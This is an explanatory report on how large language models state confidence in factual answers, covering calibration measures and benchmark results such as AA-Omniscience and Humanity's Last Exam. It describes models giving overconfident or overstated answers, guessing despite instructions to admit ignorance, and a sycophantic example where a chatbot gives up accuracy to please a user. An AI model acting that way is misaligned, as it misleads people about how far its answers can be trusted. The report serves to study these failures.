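# Overconfidence and excessive enthusiasm in the factual answers of large language models

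## What counts as an overconfident or overenthusiastic answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them all kinds of factual questions. Critics tend to complain that the answers are overconfident, meaning that they are firm where doubt is due, or overstated, meaning that they make a finding sound broader, stronger or more welcome than the evidence allows.

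An example from cardiology helps to distinguish overconfidence from overenthusiasm. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that doctors can stop with an electric shock (cardioversion), but it often comes back. Conventional wisdom is that drinking coffee makes it more likely to come back. The first randomized trial to test this, *Caffeinated Coffee Consumption or Abstinence to Reduce Atrial Fibrillation* (2025), assigned 200 coffee drinkers awaiting cardioversion either to keep drinking coffee or to give up caffeine for six months. The irregular heartbeat returned in 47% of the coffee group and 64% of the abstainers.

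A chatbot might give any of three replies. A plain reply would be "Probably not. In the one randomized trial so far, people who kept drinking about a cup a day had fewer relapses than people who stopped." A firm reply would be "Yes. Caffeine triggers atrial fibrillation, and patients must give up coffee after cardioversion." A cheerful reply would be "Great news! Coffee protects the heart and cuts the risk of atrial fibrillation by 39%, so enjoy a cup every day!"

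The reply telling the user to give up coffee is wrong on the best evidence, and its wording gives no hint of doubt. The cheerful reply has the direction right, and its number comes from the trial, which reported a 39% lower hazard of relapse, but it claims more than the trial can support. Everyone in the trial already had the condition and a habit of drinking coffee, the patients knew which group they were in, and the margin of error runs from an 11% reduction to a 58% reduction. The medical news outlet AJMC (2025) reported that researchers urged caution in interpreting the result. An enthusiastic tone is an error only when it conveys more than the evidence supports. The cheerful reply would still overstate the result without "Great news!" and the exclamation marks, and adding them to the plain reply would not make it less accurate.

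An answer can be firm without being overconfident. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The approved answer is "Yes, of course they should!", while the disapproved answer is that this is a complex question with many perspectives. In a comparable document, Anthropic asks its model Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and treats deliberate vagueness as a breach of honesty. Adding a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, can therefore be as much of a mistake as leaving one out.

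### Overstatement, hallucination and sycophancy

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, turned overstatement into something one can count. They compared chatbots' summaries with the scientific texts behind them and looked for three kinds of broadening:

- A generic claim replaces a limited one. In one paper a diabetes drug, at two specific doses, beat a placebo at controlling young patients' blood sugar over 26 weeks. In the summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option".
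- The present tense replaces the past. Coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats among the people in one study; in a ChatGPT summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- Advice replaces description. One paper's results supported the use of a Mediterranean diet for patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary had it that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

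The cheerful reply about coffee contains all three, but they are not equally serious. A change of tense may mislead nobody, while a recommendation that the researchers chose not to make can change a patient's treatment. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are legitimate when the evidence warrants them, and they did not judge whether the original papers' conclusions were sound. They tested whether summaries were faithful to the text, which is a fair test for a summary. When a user asks a question without providing a text, the answer has to be judged against all the evidence, which is much harder to establish.

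Discussions of chatbot errors also often mention hallucination and sycophancy. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and asked for an answer only if the model had one. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

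The birthday answers were both false and stated with confidence, two faults that occur together so often that many writers treat them as one. But each can occur alone. If a model gives a false date, such as 3 July, but presents it as a blind guess with one chance in 365 of being right, it hallucinates without being overconfident. A model that guesses the right day blindly and calls it certain is still overconfident. An answer can also overstate a finding without either fault. LLaMA 3.3, summarizing a trial of two drugs against blood clots after joint replacement, correctly named the better drug and hedged ("the study suggests"), but left out that the patients had osteoarthritis and that the result covered 90 days.

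Sycophancy can occur on its own. Suppose a user objects to the plain coffee reply because his own relapse followed an espresso, and the chatbot answers that he may well be right and that perhaps the trial matters less than it seemed. The chatbot invents nothing and hedges heavily, but it gives up accuracy to please him.

Sources classify these problems differently. Peters and Chin-Yee call overgeneralization a subtle form of hallucination. OpenAI's rules make more distinctions. The list reproduced in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* has separate entries for lying, sycophancy, expressing uncertainty and factual errors. These distinctions matter in practice because a test that counts only false statements will miss a true statement made with far too much confidence.

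### Three places to look for confidence

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a model to a huge collection of text so that it learns which words tend to follow which. The resulting base model can continue a document but is not yet an assistant. In post-training, they adjust it using example conversations, human judgments about which answers are better, and rewards for good results. Both stages affect how confident the finished assistant's answers are. At either stage, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

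Those token probabilities can be used to measure confidence. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6. Users normally do not see these figures. The figures also measure how likely the model is to use a particular wording, rather than how likely the answer is to be true, and a model may divide its probability among several correct ways of stating the same fact. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) made this point early and proposed having models state a probability in words instead. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael,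 BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which affects models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "therefore the answer should be: C", that sentence distorts the probability of C in the final line.

Another measure is stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked. Anyone can get it from any chatbot, but it is generated text and changes depending on how the question is asked. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six models identical answers, presented sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. The models stated up to 26% higher confidence in the answers presented as their own.

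The remaining signal of confidence is the answer's wording, such as "probably", "might", or no hedge at all. It is the only signal most readers get. Tao and colleagues had a second model read the answers and rate how much uncertainty the language conveyed. Across 80 models, these ratings tracked correctness better than either token probabilities or stated numbers. Because a model did the rating, this doesn't show that human readers get equally good information from the wording. Words are also imprecise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models put probability words in much the same order as people do, but that the probabilities they attached to those words were inaccurate.

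### Putting numbers on it

Overconfidence has to be judged over many answers, because even a perfect forecaster who gives 90% will be wrong one time in ten. The standard is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with rain forecasts, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. At a minimum, a forecaster's average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter standard is that it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on.

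Two common measures correspond to these two demands. Michael and colleagues define overconfidence over a set of questions as

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right.

A negative result means underconfidence. Psychologists also use the word for people who think themselves better than others, which this formula does not capture. Expected calibration error answers to the stricter demand. It sorts the answers into groups (bins) by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

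expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, at only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points too high |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points too low |

Average confidence is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78%. Accuracy is 70%, so overconfidence is 8 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points. It is larger because it adds the 12 points of overconfidence in one group to the 4 points of underconfidence in the other, instead of letting them partly cancel out. The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins, and would drop to 8 points if all 100 answers were in a single bin.

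The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)².

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. In the example, the 42 right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the 18 wrong ones 0.81 each. The 28 right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the 12 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 23.8, which divided by 100 answers gives a score of 0.238. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving 50% every time, and worse than the 0.21 it would have scored by giving 70% every time.

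But stating 70% every time, though perfectly calibrated, would not help a user decide which answers to check. For that, confidence must be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure, which Tao and colleagues report alongside calibration error, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example scores 0.5, since its answers are right 70% of the time at either level of confidence. Real models can be this uninformative, at least on some tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six leading models misjudge authors' ages, found that the confidence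 of five either gave no indication of which answers were correct or tended to be higher on wrong ones.

### The claim under test

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) express the popular view that people who are bad at calculus tend to admit it, whereas a language model will be "just as confident when saying something completely wrong" as when its answer is true. The 100-answer model fits this description, since its average confidence is 78% on both right and wrong answers. But the description concerns whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which is separate from overconfidence. If the model's accuracy rose to 78% at both confidence levels, it would no longer be overconfident, but its confidence would still not help a reader tell which answers were right.

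The broader claim is that overconfidence and overstatement are what typically goes wrong in chatbots' factual answers, their characteristic error. For it to hold, all of the following would have to be true:

- Confidence exceeds accuracy on the ordinary run of questions, and not only on tests that researchers have made especially hard.
- Models that lack the information usually answer anyway. They seldom abstain, that is, decline to answer with something like "I don't know".
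- Answers and summaries inflate the evidence clearly more often than they play it down.
- The two tendencies account for more of what goes wrong than outdated facts, omissions, misread questions, slips of reasoning and needless hedging do.
- The pattern appears in models from different developers and persists from one generation to the next.
- Human experts, faced with the same questions, err in some other way, or to a much smaller degree. Otherwise the error is characteristic of anyone who answers questions, and language models merely share it.

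## When models state how sure they are, how often are they right?

Models are right less often, on average, than their stated confidence implies, but the gap varies widely between models and kinds of question. In the broadest comparison, Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before collecting the data, so they could not pick an analysis to suit the results. They put six sets of questions to 11 models from five developers and asked for a probability with every answer, or for each option on multiple-choice questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

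The gap varies a great deal from one set to another. These figures are averages over the 11 models, calculated from the study's results for each model:

| Question set | Task | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college entrance test | 173 | 82% | 94% |
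| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school entrance test | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |
| LifeEval | Estimating a person's age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% |

Weighted by the number of questions, average confidence in the table is 81% and average accuracy is 72%. The 9-point gap matches the gap between the headline figures, although the averages themselves do not match those figures. The gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. A study that used only the science and reading questions would have found underconfidence.

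HaluEval is also an odd test of confidence, because the models do not answer the questions themselves. The researchers supplied an answer, which was false about half the time, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be right. "Accuracy" here is the share of supplied answers that were true. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96%, so it accepted nearly all the false answers. This is a serious failure to notice errors, but it differs from exaggerating one's own knowledge. Telling the model that the answer was its own probably made the failure worse, since models state higher confidence in answers presented that way. Without HaluEval, the overall gap shrinks to about 6 points.

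The logic puzzles produced the largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and it came entirely from seven of the 11 models. Those seven solved between 29% and 45% of the puzzles while stating an average confidence of 64% to 90%. The other four each solved at least 95%. Three of them were overconfident by less than 5 points, and the fourth, OpenAI's o3, was underconfident by 15 points.

Trivia is better evidence of how models do on ordinary questions. On BoolQ, which is not especially hard, ten of the 11 models were overconfident by 8 to 17 points. The exception was again o3, which stated 83% confidence and got 86% right. On each of the six sets, o3 was either underconfident or within 2 points of its accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) also reported much lower calibration errors for o3 than for its predecessors, on a far harder test. So overconfidence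 was common among the models of 2024 and 2025, but at least one leading model was not overconfident on these questions.

### Guessing an age at death

Trivia and logic puzzles differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. It works like this:

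1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25.
2. The model guesses how old he will be when he dies, say 78.
3. The model states the probability that its guess falls within a set number of years of the truth. The margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
4. The researchers work out the real probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance of dying at each age.

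For a guess of 78 and a margin of 5 years, the real probability is the chance that the man dies at any age from 73 to 83:

true probability = Σ (chance that he lives to age i) × (chance that he then dies at age i), for i = 73 to 83.

Scoring doesn't require waiting for anyone to die, and no single lucky or unlucky outcome affects the score. The tables also give the best possible guess for each question, and the probability that this guess succeeds shows how easy the question is. Questions are easier when the margin is wider or the starting age is higher. Someone who always made the best guess would succeed 56.8% of the time on average.

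Ten of the 11 models guessed almost that well, scoring between 53% and 55%. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48%. The models differed much more in how confident they were. When the margin was one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged 3.7 percentage points for the reasoning models and 15.0 for the chat models. The reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5% and answered 54.2% of questions correctly, while the chat models stated 66.5% and answered 52.8% correctly.

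The researchers also measured how quickly overconfidence grew as questions got harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not fall at all, provided the model's guesses are close to the best possible. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its confidence averaged about 80% whether the margin was one year or twenty.

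Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorized the life tables. The researchers had a model read the written reasoning behind every answer, and it found clear use of specific values from the tables in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Memorization cannot fully explain the advantage, however, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed clear use of these values in only one of 751 answers and still had a calibration error of 0.040. The comparison is also not a controlled experiment on reasoning, because the reasoning and chat models differ in size and age, and the chat models had instructions to reason briefly before answering.

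### Is the hard-easy effect a statistical artefact?

The hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard questions combined with underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s, and one of their explanations is that confidence is a noisy guide to the chance of being right, even without any bias. When questions get harder, accuracy drops, but confidence drops only as far as the person or model can tell that they are harder.

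A made-up example shows how far this can go. Suppose that half the questions on a test are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. A model cannot see which are which, but it has a clue that is correct three times out of four. Of the questions that look easy, it will get 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80% right. Of those that look hard, it will get 60% right. If it states exactly those figures, its calibration is perfect. But now sort the questions by their real difficulty:

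- On the hard questions, average confidence is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65%, against an accuracy of 50%.
- On the easy questions, average confidence is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%, against an accuracy of 90%.

The model appears 15 points overconfident on the hard half of the questions and 15 points underconfident on the easy half, although nobody could have done better with the same clue. A researcher who used only the hard half would report that the model is overconfident.

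This weakens any charge that rests on hard tests alone, and Michael and colleagues say it explains some of what they found, but it does not explain all of it. The model in the example has a calibration error of zero, while the chat models' error on LifeEval was 0.150. Another kind of noise, random errors in the stated confidence, could raise the calibration error, but errors in both directions would tend to cancel out in the average, and the chat models' average confidence was 14 points too high. A model that leans towards its usual success rate would also be overconfident on LifeEval if those questions are harder than the ones it usually gets, but each LifeEval question contains a clue to its difficulty. Guessing a stranger's age at death to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within twenty, and a model whose confidence stays at 80% either way is not using that information.

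Another reason, according to Michael and colleagues, is that a model can lack relevant knowledge without having any sign that it does. Other work suggests that models also judge difficulty poorly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the very hardest tasks as hard, but for the other tasks their difficulty ratings had little relation to whether they succeeded.

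A user who asks hard questions and reads 34% where the true figure is 10% gets bad information, whatever the statistical cause of the error. But while the chat models on LifeEval and most models on trivia are generally overconfident, the reasoning models on LifeEval and almost all models on easy science and reading questions are not.

### Does higher confidence mark the right answers?

Medical questions are the clearest case where stated confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar (2025) took 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, had GPT-4 reword each one twice, and gave all 1,965 versions to 12 models. Miao Xiong and colleagues reported in 2023 that stated confidence was often too high and that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. The medical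 results fit those earlier findings. Seven models were overconfident, by 18 to 34 points. GPT-3.5, for example, stated 82% confidence and got 49% right. But four of the five most accurate models were underconfident, including GPT-4o, which stated 63% confidence and got 74% right.

In both groups, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Across all 12 models, average confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. No model's average confidence was more than 6 percentage points higher on right answers, and Qwen2-7B's was 2 points higher on wrong ones. A doctor could not have used these scores to identify wrong answers, even from GPT-4o.

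Later models do better. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. They tested 15 models on the whole set three times each. Fifty questions concern physical situations, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Fifty require exact arithmetic, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last fifty ask for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

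The main measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. The researchers compared the models with a guesser that picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% confidence. It is right a quarter of the time, so its score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

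The comparison with a random guesser makes the models look worse than they are, because a random guesser is usually wrong and can score well by always stating low confidence. A fairer comparison for each model is the score it would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The last column below gives that figure for the five models and for three of the better ones.

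| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
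| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was somewhat useful after all, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's added nothing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the other models. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether the answer was right, and it would have scored far better by stating 50% for every answer. It was also among the newest models tested, so newer models are not always better calibrated. Within a generation, each developer's larger model did better than its smaller one.

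The table also shows why the most accurate model need not be the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more answers right than Claude Opus 4.6, which by itself lowers a Brier score, but Opus 4.6 made up the difference by giving lower confidence to the answers it got wrong. Their Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, and the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so Opus 4.6's official first place means little. However, Opus 4.6 had a lower expected calibration error, at 0.069 against 0.086 for Gemini. It was underconfident in all four categories.

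### The models of late 2026

A model that is cautious on one test may not be cautious on another. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote for Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 has an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46 points. (The leaderboard takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in the expected calibration error.) The organizers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it, or had done no better than chance when it was multiple-choice. This filter selected questions that those models got wrong, even if they had answered confidently. Faulty answer keys may also add to the measured error. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*,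 the research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

Even so, calibration has improved since the exam first appeared, when models got less than 10% right with calibration errors above 80 points. The current leader gets 55% right with an error of 39, and the second-placed model gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy as the second-placed model but an error of 51, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement.

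Models also differ in this way on more ordinary work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six developers' flagship models a folder of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions about them, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, and got 83% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% on 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and got 95% of those right. It was overconfident on the 20 answers where its stated confidence was in the eighties, getting only 65% right, but a reader could have learned to check those answers first. When irrelevant documents were added, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on answers stated at 90% or more was 17 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Fable 5.

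These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". The test is also small. But whatever the exact share of right answers, a model that states roughly 98% confidence in every answer doesn't help its user tell which ones are right.

The most extreme figures come from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing those that turned out to be unclear or already solved left 87. On average, the model forecast a 61.7% chance of success, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

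Solving nine open problems is a considerable feat. A forecast of success in research also differs from confidence in an answer already given, and the selection of problems inflates the gap. If a model's estimates contain any random error, a list of problems that it rates above 50% will include many that it has overrated and leave out those it has underrated. But selection alone seems unlikely to produce a gap of 51 points. A mathematician could still reasonably use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, though not as probabilities of success. The model settled four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The forecasts' AUROC was 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

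Evidence on the newest models is thin, partly because developers seldom publish it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports include results on dozens of tests, but none gives a figure for calibration, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had covered it.

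Newer models have superseded all those tested in the medical study and in the study by Michael and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well in early 2026, has had several successors. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and Scale Labs now lists results for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Even the most current studies, by Sánchez and by Khaitan and colleagues, tested the generation before these.

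## Do chatbots say "I don't know" when they do not know?

Most models usually answer even when they do not know, although as of December 2026 at least two of the leading ones seldom do. Most people never ask a chatbot for a probability, so they are mainly affected by whether it abstains or gives a false answer when it lacks a fact.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models from many developers, has a test called AA-Omniscience that measures this directly for most leading models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. Each question has one short, exact answer, and the model must answer from memory, without searching the web. The instructions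 tell it to give only the answer and to say clearly if it doesn't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

### How the test scores an abstention

A second model grades each reply. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, the grades work like this:

| Reply | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
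| 24.8 | Correct | +1 |
| 25 | Partially correct | 0 |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | −1 |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted | 0 |

The net score adds up the points and puts them on a scale from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions.

If a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for "I don't know", a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A guess with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 40% chance loses 0.2. Most tests give zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so on those any guess is worth making.

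The test's other main figure is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + questions not attempted).

This formula excludes questions the model got right, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a nearly right answer. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

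In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The rest follows by arithmetic:

- Wrong answers: 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions.
- Partially correct or not attempted: 100 − 79 − 12 = 9%.
- Hallucination rate: 12 ÷ (12 + 9) = 57%.

A model with a hallucination rate of 57% gives a wrong answer to about one question in eight. Because the published figures are rounded, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

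A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still give fewer wrong answers. The table below compares five models. The shares of wrong and remaining answers, and some of the net scores, are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
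| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 (new questions) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had less than half the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2 but gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, because it lacked the answer to far more questions.

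The lowest rates on the current list belong to two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 4% each. When they don't have the right answer, they nearly always abstain or come close. They also get fewer questions right than Fable 5.2. Neither can have got much more than 65% right, because the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings. If either Gemini model had got 70% right, it would have been wrong on only 4% of the other 30%, or about 1% of all questions, and its net score of about 69 would have put it first. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives at least a dozen more right answers than either Gemini model, but it also gives about 12 wrong answers, compared with at most 4 for each of them. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

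A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in November 2025.

### Does a high hallucination rate mean overconfidence?

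A high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model is overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Out of 100 questions, its confidence is 90% on 70, 60% on 20, and 10% on the last 10, so it answers the first 90 and abstains on the rest. It gets 63 + 12 = 75 right and 7 + 8 = 15 wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 25 questions it did not get right, is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%, which is slightly higher than Fable 5.2's. If it also abstained on the 20 questions where its confidence was 60%, its rate would drop to 19%, but its net score (right answers minus wrong answers) would fall from 60 to 56.

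A negative net score is much stronger evidence. A calibrated model that answers only when it is probably right will almost never score below zero over thousands of questions. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Nearly all the others would have scored higher by declining every question. Either they overrated their guesses, or they gave answers that were probably wrong by their own estimate, despite being told to say when they did not know. Neither the test nor a reader who sees only the answer can distinguish the two cases.

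The number of attempts also suggests that models often answer when they do not know. One model attempted 42% of the questions and all the others attempted at least 65%, but none got more than 39% right.

Some features of the test make models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough, which has the same effect as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated and filtered the questions, which may have affected its own results. The grading is also strict. When a question asks which version of a software library introduced a feature, and the answer is 1.5.0, "1.5" counts as incorrect.

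The instruction to give only the answer is probably more important. In a normal conversation, a model that is 60% sure can write "probably Faulkner County, but check the judgment". In this test, it has to either give a bare answer or admit that it doesn't know. It can add a guess to the admission without penalty. In an example from the grading instructions, a reply counts as not attempted when it says it doesn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been either of two people. But the test does not measure how well models hedge when a hedge would be the right response.

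### Changes since November 2025

Google's models have changed the most. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025, its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had learned more facts than its predecessors, but it was no more likely to abstain when it lacked one. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon have a hallucination rate of 4%.

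The two figures come from different sets of questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000. It dropped the 600 it had published and those that had become too easy to show differences between models, corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken, and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. But a change of questions seems very unlikely to turn a model that nearly always guesses into one that nearly always abstains, so the fall at Google is almost certainly real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

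Memorized questions probably don't explain good results either. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the new questions and keeps the others private. When the new set came out, the average difference between models' net scores on the two parts was only 0.2 points, across 86 models.

By contrast, the hallucination rates of Anthropic's models on the old questions rose over the summer of 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that the rate for Claude Opus 5 was 50%, 14 points higher than for Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain. Its net score still rose by 7 points. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same tendency in Fable 5.1, whose hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 got 1.8 percentage points more of the questions right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 points more of them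 wrong, so the net score didn't change.

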